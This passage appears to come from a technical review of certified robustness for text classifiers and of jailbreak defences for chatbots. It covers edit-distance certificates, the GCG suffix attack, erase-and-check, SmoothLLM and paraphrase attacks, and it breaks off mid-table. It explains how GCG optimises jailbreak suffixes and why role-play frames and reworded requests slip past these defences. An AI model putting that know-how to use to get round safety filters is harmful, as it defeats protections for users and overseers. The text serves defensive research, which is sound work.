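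Text-CRS, another certificate from 2024, claims to cover insertions and deletions. It bounds how many word vectors change, or by how much, and the total distance that words move. Deleting the first of n words moves each of the other n − 1 words forward one place and moves the empty slot n − 1 places to the end, for a total movement of 2(n − 1). Text-CRS can certify a total movement of at most n, which is less than 2(n − 1) whenever n is above 2. Huang and colleagues conclude that its radius for arbitrary deletions is zero for any text longer than two words, and they reach the same result for insertions. Their calculation assumes the worst case, where the first word is deleted and no padding follows the text. Text-CRS could still cover a deletion near the end, but an attacker can choose to delete an earlier word.

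In tests with actual attacks, CERT-ED did better than RanMASK against word swaps and typos on all five datasets. It did worse on the shorter texts against two attacks that can insert words, which only CERT-ED's certificate covers. On the news topics, it kept 67.9 percent accuracy under an attack called Clare, compared with 77.3 percent for RanMASK. RanMASK probably scored higher partly because it answers more slowly and each attack had a ten-minute limit. Clare made an average of 4,253 queries against RanMASK and 8,891 against CERT-ED.

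Zargarbashi and colleagues show that CERT-ED's certified accuracy on the news topics fell from 84.7 percent for one edit to 60.3 percent for three and 14.5 percent for five. They also propose a check that runs the model once, whereas a smoothing certificate may need thousands of runs. The check guarantees only that, on average, no more than a chosen share of inputs (5 percent by default) will pass it despite a changed label. This guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't control which clean texts arrive, so it doesn't cover a spammer who writes new messages until one gets through.

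### What counts as one edit

A budget of five edits means little unless the unit being edited is specified. CERT-ED includes the rule for splitting text into tokens in its threat model, and this rule need not match the classifier's tokenizer. Huang and colleagues split text at spaces, so one edit changes, adds or removes a whole word. The same change can have a very different size when counted in characters.

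| Change | Character edits | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| "good" to "bad" | 3 | 1 |
| "fantastic" to "fantsatic" | 2 | 1 |
| "fantastic" to "fan tastic" | 1 | 2 |
| Adding "not" and a space | 4 | 1 |

A word-level edit radius of 5 covers any number of typos confined to five words, but it covers inserting a space into only two words, because each split takes two edits (replacing one word and inserting another). Inserting spaces is one of the simplest ways to evade a filter, and the ROCKET attack described earlier uses it.

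Counting edits in the model's own tokens would give them different sizes again. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured this for five families of tokenizer. With a tenth of the text corrupted at random, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, because the tokenizer broke the misspelt word into unfamiliar pieces. Deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. A limit of two model tokens would therefore exclude a typical typo but allow a missing "not". Token counts don't measure the effect on the model either, since word edits shifted its internal representation about three times as much as character edits that changed the same number of tokens.

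### Certificates for characters

Abad Rocamora and colleagues produced the first practical certificates for more than one character edit that don't rely on random sampling. Their method, LipsLev, computes a number G such that one edit can change the winning label's lead over another label by at most G. If the lead is 3.4 and G is 1, three edits cannot overturn it. The certified radius, measured in edits, is the smallest value of ⌊lead/G⌋ across the rival labels. They find G by multiplying limits for each layer, and they scale the layers during training to keep G at or below 1.

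On the news topics, their most accurate network classified 74.8 percent of unaltered texts correctly. LipsLev certified 38.8 percent of texts against one character edit and 13.9 percent against two. Trying every one-edit variant showed that 62.1 percent were safe, so LipsLev failed to certify more than a third of the safe texts. With two edits, 46.5 percent withstood a strong attack, though a better attack might have broken more. LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for trying every variant.

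Keeping G small also made the networks less accurate. On single-sentence film reviews, accuracy for the same kind of network fell from 87 percent with ordinary training to 67 percent with scaled layers. LipsLev works only for convolutional networks, while modern language models are transformers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three obstacles to extending it to transformers: tokenizers merge characters before the model processes them, transformers do badly on some tasks when their input is split into single characters, and there is no overall limit on how sharply a transformer's output can change.

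### One edit that reverses the answer

Inserting one word, "not", turns "I would recommend this film" into a negative review. A classifier that labels both sentences correctly must give them different labels, so its true radius at the first sentence is zero. If a classifier has a certified radius of 1 at that sentence, it must mislabel at least one of the two.

Random deletion makes this kind of mistake more likely. At a deletion rate of 90 percent, "not" remains in one copy in ten, so inserting it can change a label's vote share by at most ten points. If the winning label leads by more than 20 points, inserting the word cannot change the classifier's prediction. CERT-ED lost the most accuracy on film reviews, about five points, and Huang and colleagues suggest that single words such as "not" matter more there. They also acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks. Two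 edits usually don't change the verdict of a 231-word film review, or the topic of a news story. For short texts, even the smallest budget is invalid, because one word can change the correct answer.

A larger edit budget covers more harmless rewordings, but it can still include edits that reverse the meaning. For the sentence "Skip the film and buy the soundtrack", the harmless rewording "Buy the soundtrack and skip the film" is four word edits away, but "See the film and buy the soundtrack", which reverses the verdict, is only one edit away. Any Levenshtein ball around the original sentence that contains the harmless version therefore also contains the reversal. In the AdaptDel paper, Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

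Large language models can also be too stable under small edits, even without training for certificates. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models from mid-2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, altered versions of 50 well-known programming problems. One kind of change reversed a key word, for example from "max" to "min", so the original solution should no longer be correct. They ran each answer on the tests for the original problem and counted a failure as a sign that the model had responded to the change. Only 54 percent of the answers failed, and the rest still solved the original problem.

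One reason was the function name, which describes the task in problems on such sites. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced it with a neutral name, the share of answers that still passed the old tests fell from 46 to 34 percent. Versions of the models that reason at length before answering were no better at noticing the changes.

The 54 percent probably overstates how often models adapted correctly. A wrong answer also fails the old tests, and the models failed 8 to 15 percent of the problems before any change. The figure also covers prompts with up to ten successive changes, and failures became more common as the changes accumulated. On the other hand, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes, and some may have left the old solution valid. The problems were also famous enough for the models to have memorised the answers, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. It does show why a stable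 answer is not enough, because a robustness test that allowed one-word edits would have counted each model that ignored "min" as robust.

### Where an edit budget fits the attacker

An edit budget suits an attacker who has to keep most of a particular text and for whom each further change takes effort. Some malware attacks come close to this, altering a program in small steps that preserve its function, with the distance from the original growing roughly in line with the number of steps. Huang and colleagues therefore treat edit distance as a reasonable proxy for the attacker's effort. They can also count a whole machine instruction as one edit, which is closer to how such attackers work. The proxy fails when an attacker can change a lot in one step. For example, if the file format lets an attacker append a kilobyte of unused data, that one step adds eight times as many bytes as a 128-byte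 radius allows.

Spam fits an edit-distance threat model when the sender has a particular message to deliver and misspells the words that would mark it as spam. A sender might plausibly alter six to ten words in a 228-word email, and the certified radii cover that many changes.

Disguised abuse is harder to certify, even though the disguise may be a single misspelt insult. The toxic tweets in the ROCKET experiment average 14 words. At a deletion rate of 90 percent, 23 percent of the copies of a tweet that long would be empty, and most of the others would lack the insult. The budget describes the attacker well, but the smoothed classifier has too little text left to recognise the abuse.

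The number of edits is a poor measure of how much effort they take someone at a keyboard. Pasting in a paragraph takes seconds and adds a hundred words. Moving a ten-word sentence to another part of an email can count as 20 edits (ten deletions and ten insertions) and usually changes nothing a reader would care about. ROCKET added 180 copies of a friendly word to each toxic tweet, which is far more edits than any all-edits radius in the CERT-ED experiments covers.

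The larger radius for insertions wouldn't help with those tweets. The defender votes on the padded version, where about 13 of every 14 words are the friendly word. If the padding changes the majority vote, the certificate will guarantee the wrong label. Erase-and-check avoids this because it doesn't take a majority vote. It removes tokens, runs a filter on what remains, and looks for one remainder that the filter flags.

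## Text added to a prompt

An attacker who only adds text to a harmful request leaves the whole request in the prompt, where a defence can look for it. The best-known certificate for chatbots relies on this. Researchers came to focus on added text because the first strong automatic attack on chatbots used it.

### How suffixes became the standard attack

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The attacker picks the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is", and searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin that way, hoping that it will then carry on. GCG starts from a string of placeholder tokens and repeats three steps:

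1. It uses the model's gradients to estimate, for each position in the suffix, which replacement tokens would most raise the probability of the compliant opening.
2. It makes a batch of candidate suffixes, each with one token replaced by one of those promising alternatives.
3. It runs the model on every candidate and keeps the best one.

With the default settings, this takes 500 rounds of 512 candidates, or 256,000 runs of the model. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish.

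Computing gradients requires the model's weights, but suffixes found on open models also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Kumar and colleagues note that a 20-token suffix could reduce GPT-3.5's refusal rate on harmful requests to 16 percent. Suffixes carried over less well in a later test, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which used harder requests and a stricter judge. Suffixes built on the open model Vicuna succeeded 47 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and 4 percent on GPT-4.

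GCG never edits the request itself, because Zou and colleagues wanted one suffix that would work with any request a user might type. This also made the perturbation set unusually easy for defenders to define, since it needs only a limit on the number of added tokens, with no synonym list or measure of meaning. Researchers still use this perturbation set. The defence *Snare* (2026) defines its attacker as someone who appends an optimised suffix to a harmful question, and *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) reports a 45 percent success rate on GPT-4o for suffixes written by a model trained on earlier ones.

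### Suffix, insertion and infusion

Kumar and colleagues define three sets of altered prompts. In each, P is the original request, α is the attacker's text, l is the maximum number of tokens in α, and the plus sign joins texts end to end.

- **Suffix:** every P + α in which α has at most l tokens.
- **Insertion:** every P₁ + α + P₂ in which P₁ and P₂ are the two parts of P, so the attacker's text is one unbroken block at any position.
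- **Infusion:** every text made by scattering at most l tokens through P in any positions.

Each set contains the one before it. Infusion is a Levenshtein ball that permits only insertions. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, and they included infusion to show that their method could cover it. They also considered an intermediate case with k separate inserted blocks.

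Every text in these sets contains all of P's tokens in their original order. With an unlimited budget, the infusion set would contain exactly the texts with that property. An attack can therefore fall outside the sets either by adding too many tokens, which a larger budget would cover, or by removing or replacing part of the request, which no budget would cover.

### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check needs a safety filter, which is any program that labels a text "harmful" or "safe", and a maximum number of tokens to erase, d. For suffixes it works as follows:

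1. It runs the filter on the prompt as received.
2. It erases the last token and runs the filter on the rest, then does the same with the last two tokens erased, and so on up to d.
3. It labels the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any of these texts, and safe only if the filter flagged none.

Suppose the request is "Write a phishing email", where each word counts as one token. The attacker adds three tokens, shown here as x, y and z, and d is 4.

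| Tokens erased | Text the filter receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | Write a phishing email x y z |
| 1 | Write a phishing email x y |
| 2 | Write a phishing email x |
| 3 | **Write a phishing email** |
| 4 | Write a phishing |

The added tokens may fool the filter on the first three texts, but the fourth text doesn't contain them.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Suppose the filter flags P on its own and the attacker adds m tokens, where m is at most d. Erase-and-check tries every number of erasures from zero to d, so one attempt removes exactly the added tokens and leaves P. The filter flags P, and one flag is enough to label the whole prompt harmful. The proof assumes nothing about which tokens the attacker chose, how the attacker found them, or how much the attacker knows about the filter, so it also holds for new attacks that stay within the set of allowed edits.

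For insertion, erase-and-check removes every block of up to d consecutive tokens in turn, so one attempt removes the attacker's block. For infusion, it removes every combination of up to d tokens in turn. If the filter's answers vary randomly, as a language model's may, the guarantee becomes that erase-and-check is at least as likely to flag the altered prompt as the filter is to flag P alone.

The method works because only the label "harmful" needs protection. It wouldn't work for a sentiment classifier, because erasing words from a film review might leave some versions that look positive and others that look negative, with no rule for choosing between them.

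### The cost of checking every erasure

How many texts the filter must check depends heavily on where the attacker may put the added tokens. In the table, n is the length of the prompt as received, and O(d) means the work grows at most in proportion to d. The last column gives the number of filter runs for a 40-token prompt when d is 20.

| Where the attacker may add text | Growth in filter runs | Runs for the 40-token prompt |
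|---|---|---|
| At the end | O(d) | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | O(nd) | 611 |
| In k blocks anywhere | O((nd)^k) | Fewer than 640,000 for two blocks |
| Scattered anywhere | O(n^d) | About 619 billion |

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. They asked Llama 2 whether a text was harmful, and they trained DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, for the same task. With DistilBERT, checking for one inserted block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds with a limit of two tokens, 4.59 seconds with four and 28.11 seconds with six. Llama 2 was so much slower that they stopped at 12 tokens for an inserted block and three for scattered tokens.

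They also tested faster versions of the defence that lack its guarantee. They adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter, and 12 added tokens were enough to reduce its detection rate on harmful requests from 100 percent to zero. Running the filter on a random 30 percent of the possible suffix erasures brought detection back above 90 percent, even with 20 added tokens. The sample would include the exact erasure that restores the request only about 30 percent of the time, so the filter must often have flagged the request with a few stray tokens attached or a few words missing. A second version repeatedly erases the token whose removal most raises the filter's "harmful" score, and it detected over 94 percent of the harmful requests after nine rounds. The suffixes were designed against the filter alone, so an attacker who designed them against these faster versions might do better.

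### What the 92 percent measures

The certified accuracy of erase-and-check is the filter's accuracy on harmful requests with nothing added, so Kumar and colleagues calculated it without running any attacks. They gave the filters plainly worded requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and counted how many each one flagged. Llama 2 flagged 92 percent of 520 requests, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 requests held out from its training.

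The figure is therefore the same for budgets of 20 and 200 tokens, and for suffix, insertion and infusion. A larger budget extends the guarantee to more prompts but increases the running time and the number of false alarms. The 92 percent is also weak evidence of how well the filter would handle requests worded less plainly than those in AdvBench. If a filter recognises only half of the requests in another collection, its certified accuracy there is 50 percent. Llama 2 misses the remaining 8 percent of the AdvBench requests even without an attack.

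A filter that flagged every text would have a certified accuracy of 100 percent, so the results on safe prompts matter just as much. When erasing up to 20 tokens from the end, erase-and-check passed 97 percent of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98 percent using DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts for this test.

Each extra erasure gives the filter another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one safe text in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, 21 runs would produce a false alarm on 2 percent of safe prompts and 611 runs on 46 percent. Mistakes on such similar texts are not independent, so the increase should be smaller, but Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts did fall faster for insertion than for suffixes. DistilBERT lost less accuracy, probably because its training data included safe prompts with parts erased.

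The guarantee itself causes some false alarms. "Write a phishing email quiz for new staff" is a reasonable request from someone who runs security training, but it is also "Write a phishing email" with four words added, so it belongs to the harmful request's suffix set. If the filter flags the shorter text, erase-and-check must flag the longer one too, however good the filter is. Ordinary words can change a request's purpose in this way, though gibberish rarely would.

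### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, measured how easily GCG's suffixes break. Without a defence, the suffixes succeeded 98 percent of the time on Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama 2. For some kinds of random change, altering a tenth of a suffix's characters was enough to bring the success rate below 1 percent. A defender doesn't know which part of a prompt is the suffix, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM scrambles the whole prompt:

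1. It makes N copies of the prompt and changes a share q of the characters in each. It may replace characters at random positions, replace one unbroken stretch, or insert new ones.
2. It runs the chatbot on every copy.
3. A judge program decides which of the answers are jailbroken.
4. SmoothLLM takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers from the winning side. A tie counts as a refusal to be jailbroken.

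This defense can protect a model whose weights the defender can't see, but it requires N runs of the chatbot per prompt. With two copies, each with a tenth of its characters replaced at random positions, GCG's success rate fell from 98 to 13.9 percent on Vicuna and from 52 to 3.1 percent on Llama 2. With more than six copies, it fell below 1 percent on both.

Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. GCG can't compute gradients through random character changes, so they optimised suffixes against a similar defence that allows gradients, then used those suffixes on SmoothLLM. They worked no better than ordinary suffixes. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one way of adapting the attack.

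Scrambling also makes harmless prompts harder to understand. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5 percent of the characters lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7 to 70.3 percent. With heavier scrambling, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and some judges count that reply as a jailbreak because it isn't a refusal. Robey and colleagues recovered much of the lost quality with a variant that uses the copies only to decide whether a prompt is an attack. If the vote finds no jailbreak, the chatbot answers the original prompt.

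### A guarantee that assumes something about the attack

The mathematical guarantee for SmoothLLM applies to suffixes that are **k-unstable**. A suffix S has this property if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of its characters have changed and succeeds whenever fewer have. Let α be the chance that one scrambled copy does not jailbreak the model. (In this part of the mathematics, α is a probability and no longer the attacker's text.) The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies resist, which happens with probability

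**DSP = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.**

DSP is the defence success probability, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies. If the suffix is k-unstable, α is the chance that at least k of the random changes alter characters in the suffix. This chance is easy to calculate.

Erase-and-check's guarantee covers every suffix of at most d tokens. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers every suffix that stops working when k characters change, and these are exactly the attacks that scrambling is good at breaking. The only way to find out whether a suffix belongs to this second set is to scramble it and run the model.

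In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, published in November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested whether the assumption holds even for ordinary GCG suffixes. They took 500 harmful requests, attacked Llama 2 and Vicuna, and measured how the success rate fell as they changed more characters. It declined gradually and levelled off above zero. For changes at random positions on Llama 2, their fitted curve for i changed characters was

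**success rate ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376 i) + 0.013.**

They suggest that each suffix depends on a few critical characters. If every change had the same independent chance p of hitting a critical character, the attack would survive i changes with probability (1 − p)^i, which has the same shape as the fitted curve. The fitted rate of decline corresponds to a p of about 31 percent. The constant term, 0.013, is the share of attacks that survive no matter how many characters change.

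The strict assumption favours the defender because it counts some altered suffixes as harmless when they still work, though Kumarappan and Mehrotra call it "overly conservative". They replace it with a weaker assumption, that after k or more changes the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε, and call suffixes that satisfy it **(k, ε)-unstable**. Setting ε to zero restores the old guarantee against such changes.

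Their worked example is an organisation that wants to stop at least 95 percent of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts an ε of 0.05. The fitted curve first drops below 5 percent at six changed characters, so k is 6. The prompt has 240 characters, of which the last 100 are the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes a tenth of the prompt, or 24 characters. On average, 10 of those fall in the suffix. The chance that exactly i of them do is

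**C(100, i) × C(140, 24 − i) / C(240, 24).**

Adding this up for every i from 6 upwards gives 0.978. A copy with at least six changes in the suffix resists with probability at least 0.95, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929, even if every copy with fewer changes there jailbreaks the model.

| Copies | Lower bound on the chance that the defence succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% |
| 2 | 99.5% |
| 10 | More than 99.99% |

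Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies, though by this calculation two would meet the 95 percent target.

These high figures depend on how the surviving attacks are distributed across suffixes. The value of ε is an average over many suffixes, but the formula requires a value that holds for the particular suffix used in the attack. Suppose that 5 percent of suffixes survive any number of changes and the other 95 percent always fail after six. The average success rate after six changes is 5 percent, as the example assumes. But every copy of a surviving suffix jailbreaks the model, so about 5 percent of attacks still succeed however many copies are used. An attacker who can test suffixes in advance would keep only the ones that survive.

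The numbers also depend on the kind of scrambling. When Kumarappan and Mehrotra instead changed one unbroken stretch of characters, one fitted curve levelled off at 4.3 percent. Reaching 5 percent on that curve would take 28 changed characters, but SmoothLLM changes only 24 in the example prompt. With an ε of 0.05, the formula for (k, ε)-unstable suffixes would therefore give no guarantee.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a simpler rule for any defence that votes over altered copies. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, it is enough that

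**α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).**

For ten copies and a 95 percent target, the rule requires α, the probability that a single copy resists the attack, to be at least 0.89. The rule is cautious, since the exact formula requires only about 0.70, but both values are well above one half. If most copies jailbreak the model, a majority vote makes the result worse. When α is 0.2, for example, a vote over ten copies resists only 3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single copy.

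### A role-play frame and a reworded request

An attacker might surround "Write a phishing email" with several paragraphs of role-play in which a character is asked to carry out the request. This is still an insertion, because the original words remain in order, with one block of text added before them and another after. But the added text runs to hundreds of tokens, so the guarantee for 20 tokens doesn't apply. Erasing up to 20 tokens from the end leaves most of the role-play in place.

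A defender could in principle raise the budget. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) found that neither defence gave consistent protection against role-play and reworded prompts, which averaged about 396 tokens in its collection. Checking a prompt of that length for any two inserted blocks of up to 380 tokens could take as many as 23 billion filter runs. But if the attacker may add text only before and after the request, the request must be one unbroken stretch of the prompt. A 396-token prompt has 78,606 such stretches, and a small, fast filter might be able to check them all.

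The harder problem would be false alarms, because the procedure would flag any prompt containing a passage that looks like a harmful request when read on its own. That would include a news report that quotes such a request, a scene from a crime novel, and a teacher's request for help marking an exercise on phishing.

SmoothLLM has a different difficulty with the frame, because a capable model can usually still follow a story after a tenth of its characters have been changed. At about four characters per token, a 396-token prompt has around 1,600 characters, of which SmoothLLM would change 160. If the frame still works after that many changes, it isn't k-unstable for any k that the scrambling can reach, and the guaranteed probability of a successful defence is zero. The vote may then favour the attacker, since most copies jailbreak the model.

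A request reworded from the start also lies outside the suffix, insertion and infusion sets at every budget. An attacker might describe the email and its purpose without using the word "phishing". Erasing parts of that text can't produce "Write a phishing email", because the text doesn't contain the word. A defender can treat the reworded request as a new starting text, and the guarantee then covers anything the attacker adds to it, but only if the filter flags the reworded request on its own. The 92 percent figure doesn't measure how often the filter does this. SmoothLLM has no separate suffix to break in a reworded request, because the whole prompt is the attack.

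Chao and colleagues tested both defences on such prompts. They used Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognise harmful text, as the filter in erase-and-check and as the judge in SmoothLLM. They let erase-and-check erase up to 20 tokens. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna. The role-play template is a popular handwritten one, and the last attack combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search.

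| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 80% | 4% | 17% |
| Role-play template | 90% | 73% | 1% |
| Reworded request (PAIR) | 69% | 55% | 0% |
| Template with searched suffix | 89% | 68% | 24% |

SmoothLLM stopped most of the fragile suffixes but relatively few of the attacks that rely on meaning, which is about what its assumption would predict. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found the same difference. When they scrambled PAIR's prompts, its success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher. Robey and colleagues had reported better results. In their tests, SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and cut the random-search attack's to nearly zero, but they tested the random-search attack on a different set of requests.

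Erase-and-check did best on prompts that its guarantee doesn't cover. Llama Guard evidently recognised the harmful purpose of nearly all the role-play and reworded prompts. That is a good test result for the filter, but it is measured robustness and doesn't follow from the proof. Chao and colleagues reused prompts that had worked on the undefended model and didn't adapt them to either defence. An attacker who could query the filter might find a role-play scenario or a rewording that it misses, and erasing tokens would then be unlikely to help.

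The certificate does apply to the 17 percent for GCG, provided that the suffixes were no longer than the usual 20 tokens. Erase-and-check passes a prompt only if the filter passes every erased version, including the one that leaves just the original request. So Llama Guard must also have missed those requests when they stood alone.

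## Paraphrase and rewriting that keeps the meaning

The set that would contain a reworded request is the paraphrase set, which holds every text with the same meaning as the original. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, write SemEq(x, x′) for a function that equals 1 if two texts mean the same and 0 if they don't. In that notation, the paraphrase set is

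**B(x) = { x′ : SemEq(x, x′) = 1 }.**

For any task where the right answer depends only on meaning, this set is valid by definition, but nobody has a program that computes SemEq.

Nobody can list every paraphrase of a text that keeps its meaning either, because there is no longest one. As the soundtrack sentence showed, an edit budget large enough to allow a harmless rewording can also allow one that reverses the meaning. People also moved further from the original than a program did when Ribeiro and colleagues asked them to rephrase review sentences to fool a classifier. Their versions were 43.3 character edits from the originals on average, compared with 9.0 for the program's paraphrases. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) found that paraphrases that made a question-answering model fail were slightly longer and more complex than the rest, but length alone did not clearly separate the two groups.

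### Early paraphrase attacks

Researchers can't search every rewrite that keeps a sentence's meaning, so they search the ones a program can generate. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a network to rewrite a sentence in a requested grammatical structure. They built over 50 million training pairs by translating Czech sentences into English and pairing each translation with the existing English version, and they used a parser to label the structure of each sentence. To attack a classifier, they rewrote each sentence in ten common structures and discarded rewrites that had too little in common with the original.

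At least one rewrite turned a correct answer into a wrong one for 41.8 percent of film-review sentences. Ten plain back-translations through Czech did so for 20.2 percent. Crowdworkers labelled a sample of the successful rewrites, and 77.1 percent of their labels matched the original, so perhaps a quarter of the attacks were invalid. One printed rewrite dropped "moody, heartbreaking" from the start of a favourable review.

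Adding such rewrites to the training data lowered the rate from 41.8 percent to 31.4 percent. Iyyer and colleagues caution that the drop shows robustness only to the structures they used.

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted rules that a developer could read and fix. Their program translated sentences into Portuguese and French and back, kept the paraphrases that changed a model's answer, and looked for replacements that worked on many sentences. The table shows how often four of these rules changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

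| Rule | Task | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "What is" becomes "What's" | Questions about a paragraph | 2% |
| "color" becomes "colour" | Questions about a picture | 2.2% |
| "film" becomes "movie" | Sentiment of film reviews | 1% |
| "is" becomes "was" | Sentiment of film reviews | 4% |

The program aimed to keep only rules that its own scoring model judged to preserve meaning at least 90 percent of the time. Human experts were stricter, accepting on average 17.3 of 20 rules for the sentiment task and only 8.7 for questions about pictures. Retraining on the accepted rules cut the error rate on sentences altered by those same rules from 12.6 percent to 3.4 percent for the sentiment task and 1.4 percent for questions about pictures.

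### A similarity score in place of meaning

Most attacks replace SemEq with a score from a sentence encoder. If e(x) is the encoder's vector for text x, the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

**S(x, x′) = e(x) · e(x′) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x′)‖).**

The attack accepts x′ if S(x, x′) ≥ ε, so in practice the perturbation set is every text that scores at least ε. If an encoder gave two sentences the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), their cosine similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96.

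The threshold ε varies widely. TextBugger required 0.8 and TextFooler 0.5, both with the same encoder, while the stricter tests of word swaps described earlier required 0.98. The same threshold also allows more changes in a longer text, because each changed word has less effect on the text's vector. For this reason, TextFooler compares only a 15-word window around each swap.

An encoder is itself a language model that an attack can fool. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, John Morris describes a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Given "Two bearded men sit side by side", it correctly accepts "Two men are sitting down". An attack changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly reports a contradiction. The encoder scores the similarity of the two versions at 0.93, so a standard evaluation would accept the change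 as a paraphrase and count the classifier's correct answer as a failure. Morris calls this a second-order adversarial example because it fools the model that checks the meaning.

To find out how common such cases might be, Morris ran two attacks on texts from three datasets:

- The first swapped words for dictionary synonyms until a classifier changed its answer, subject to the similarity threshold.
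- The second ignored the classifier. It swapped at least three words for antonyms and succeeded if the similarity score stayed above the threshold.

Morris repeated both attacks at many thresholds on nine classifiers, scoring similarity with either the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which TextFooler uses, or BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token. A good scorer should let through many synonym attacks before it lets through many antonym attacks. Morris measured this by the area under a curve, scaled so that 0 is useless and higher is better. USE scored between 0.38 and 0.73, and BERTScore between 0.29 and 0.59. USE scored higher for every classifier, though once by only 0.001.

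At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack, which Morris takes as a sign that most published adversarial examples are real mistakes by the classifier. That inference is fairly loose, because ordinary attacks don't look for antonyms on purpose, and the experiment counts a swap as a change of meaning without asking a reader. Even a real change of meaning may leave the correct label unchanged. In one printed example, the attack replaced "please", "love" and "young" in a review with their opposites but left in the prediction that science fiction fans "will stomp away in disgust".

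Testing a scorer on ordinary paraphrases doesn't show how it will do under attack. BERTScore was better than USE at recognising paraphrases in PAWS, a dataset whose false paraphrases reuse the words of the original, but both gave true and false paraphrases such similar scores that no threshold would separate them well.

### Four changes to a request

Even if we could judge perfectly whether a rewrite keeps a prompt's meaning, we still wouldn't know which rewrites belong in a chatbot's perturbation set. An attacker wants particular content in the answer, and can change the prompt's meaning while still requesting that content. The table lists four kinds of change to test this.

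| Change | Example | Same meaning? | Same content requested? | Same right response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Which cleaning products make a toxic gas?" becomes "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" | No | Largely | No, if the first comes from someone planning harm |
| Past tense | "How do thieves open this lock?" becomes "How did thieves open this lock?" | No | Yes, if the method still works | Depends on whether it still works |
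| Translation | "Write a phishing email", put into Chinese | Yes | Yes | Yes, a refusal, though in Chinese |
| Fictional purpose | "Write a phishing email" becomes a request for a scene in which a con artist sends one | No | Only if the scene includes a usable email | Depends on what the scene includes |

Negation is the clearest case of an edit that changes a question's meaning but leaves the content of the answer largely the same. The second question about cleaning products is a request for ordinary safety advice, and a chatbot would be wrong to refuse it, yet the answer includes much the same products.

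Whether a change of tense matters depends on the task. Changing "is" to "was" rarely affects whether a review is favourable, so a sentiment classifier that changes its label under the rule in the previous table has a real weakness. Applying the same rule to "Who is the prime minister?" changes the correct answer. Putting a request about a crime, such as picking a lock, in the past tense makes it sound historical, but the information is just as useful to a thief if the same lock is still in use.

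Translation replaces the words but keeps the meaning, so it belongs in the set of allowed paraphrases as much as an English rewording does. This doesn't hold for tasks about the wording itself, such as counting the letters in a sentence.

A fictional purpose changes the request, and the right response can be to help. A novelist's scene can work without an email that would fool anyone. But if the chatbot writes a complete, convincing email inside the story, the attacker can copy it and discard the rest.

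Two sets are therefore easy to confuse. The paraphrase set contains the texts that mean the same as x. The attacker's set contains every prompt whose full answer would include the content x asks for:

**H(x) = { x′ : a full answer to x′ would contain what x requests }.**

H(x) covers real misuse much better, but it isn't valid for a claim about refusals because it includes safety questions and stories that a chatbot should help with. Claiming instead that no answer to any prompt in H(x) contains the harmful content would avoid this problem, but testing that means judging answers instead of prompts, and it again depends on the undefined word "harmful".

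### Rewriting as a defence

A defender can rewrite prompts too. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) kept SmoothLLM's majority vote over altered copies of a prompt but replaced its random character changes with rewrites by a language model. They used seven kinds of rewrite, which they call "semantics-preserving": correcting spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. A small network trained on attacks and harmless prompts selects which kinds to apply to each prompt.

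The table shows results on Vicuna for 50 harmful requests. AutoDAN, like PAIR, produces readable prompts. The attacks targeted the undefended model in the first three columns of figures and the defended model in the next two. The last column gives the share of requirements the model met in a test of harmless instructions.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, adaptive | Requirements met |
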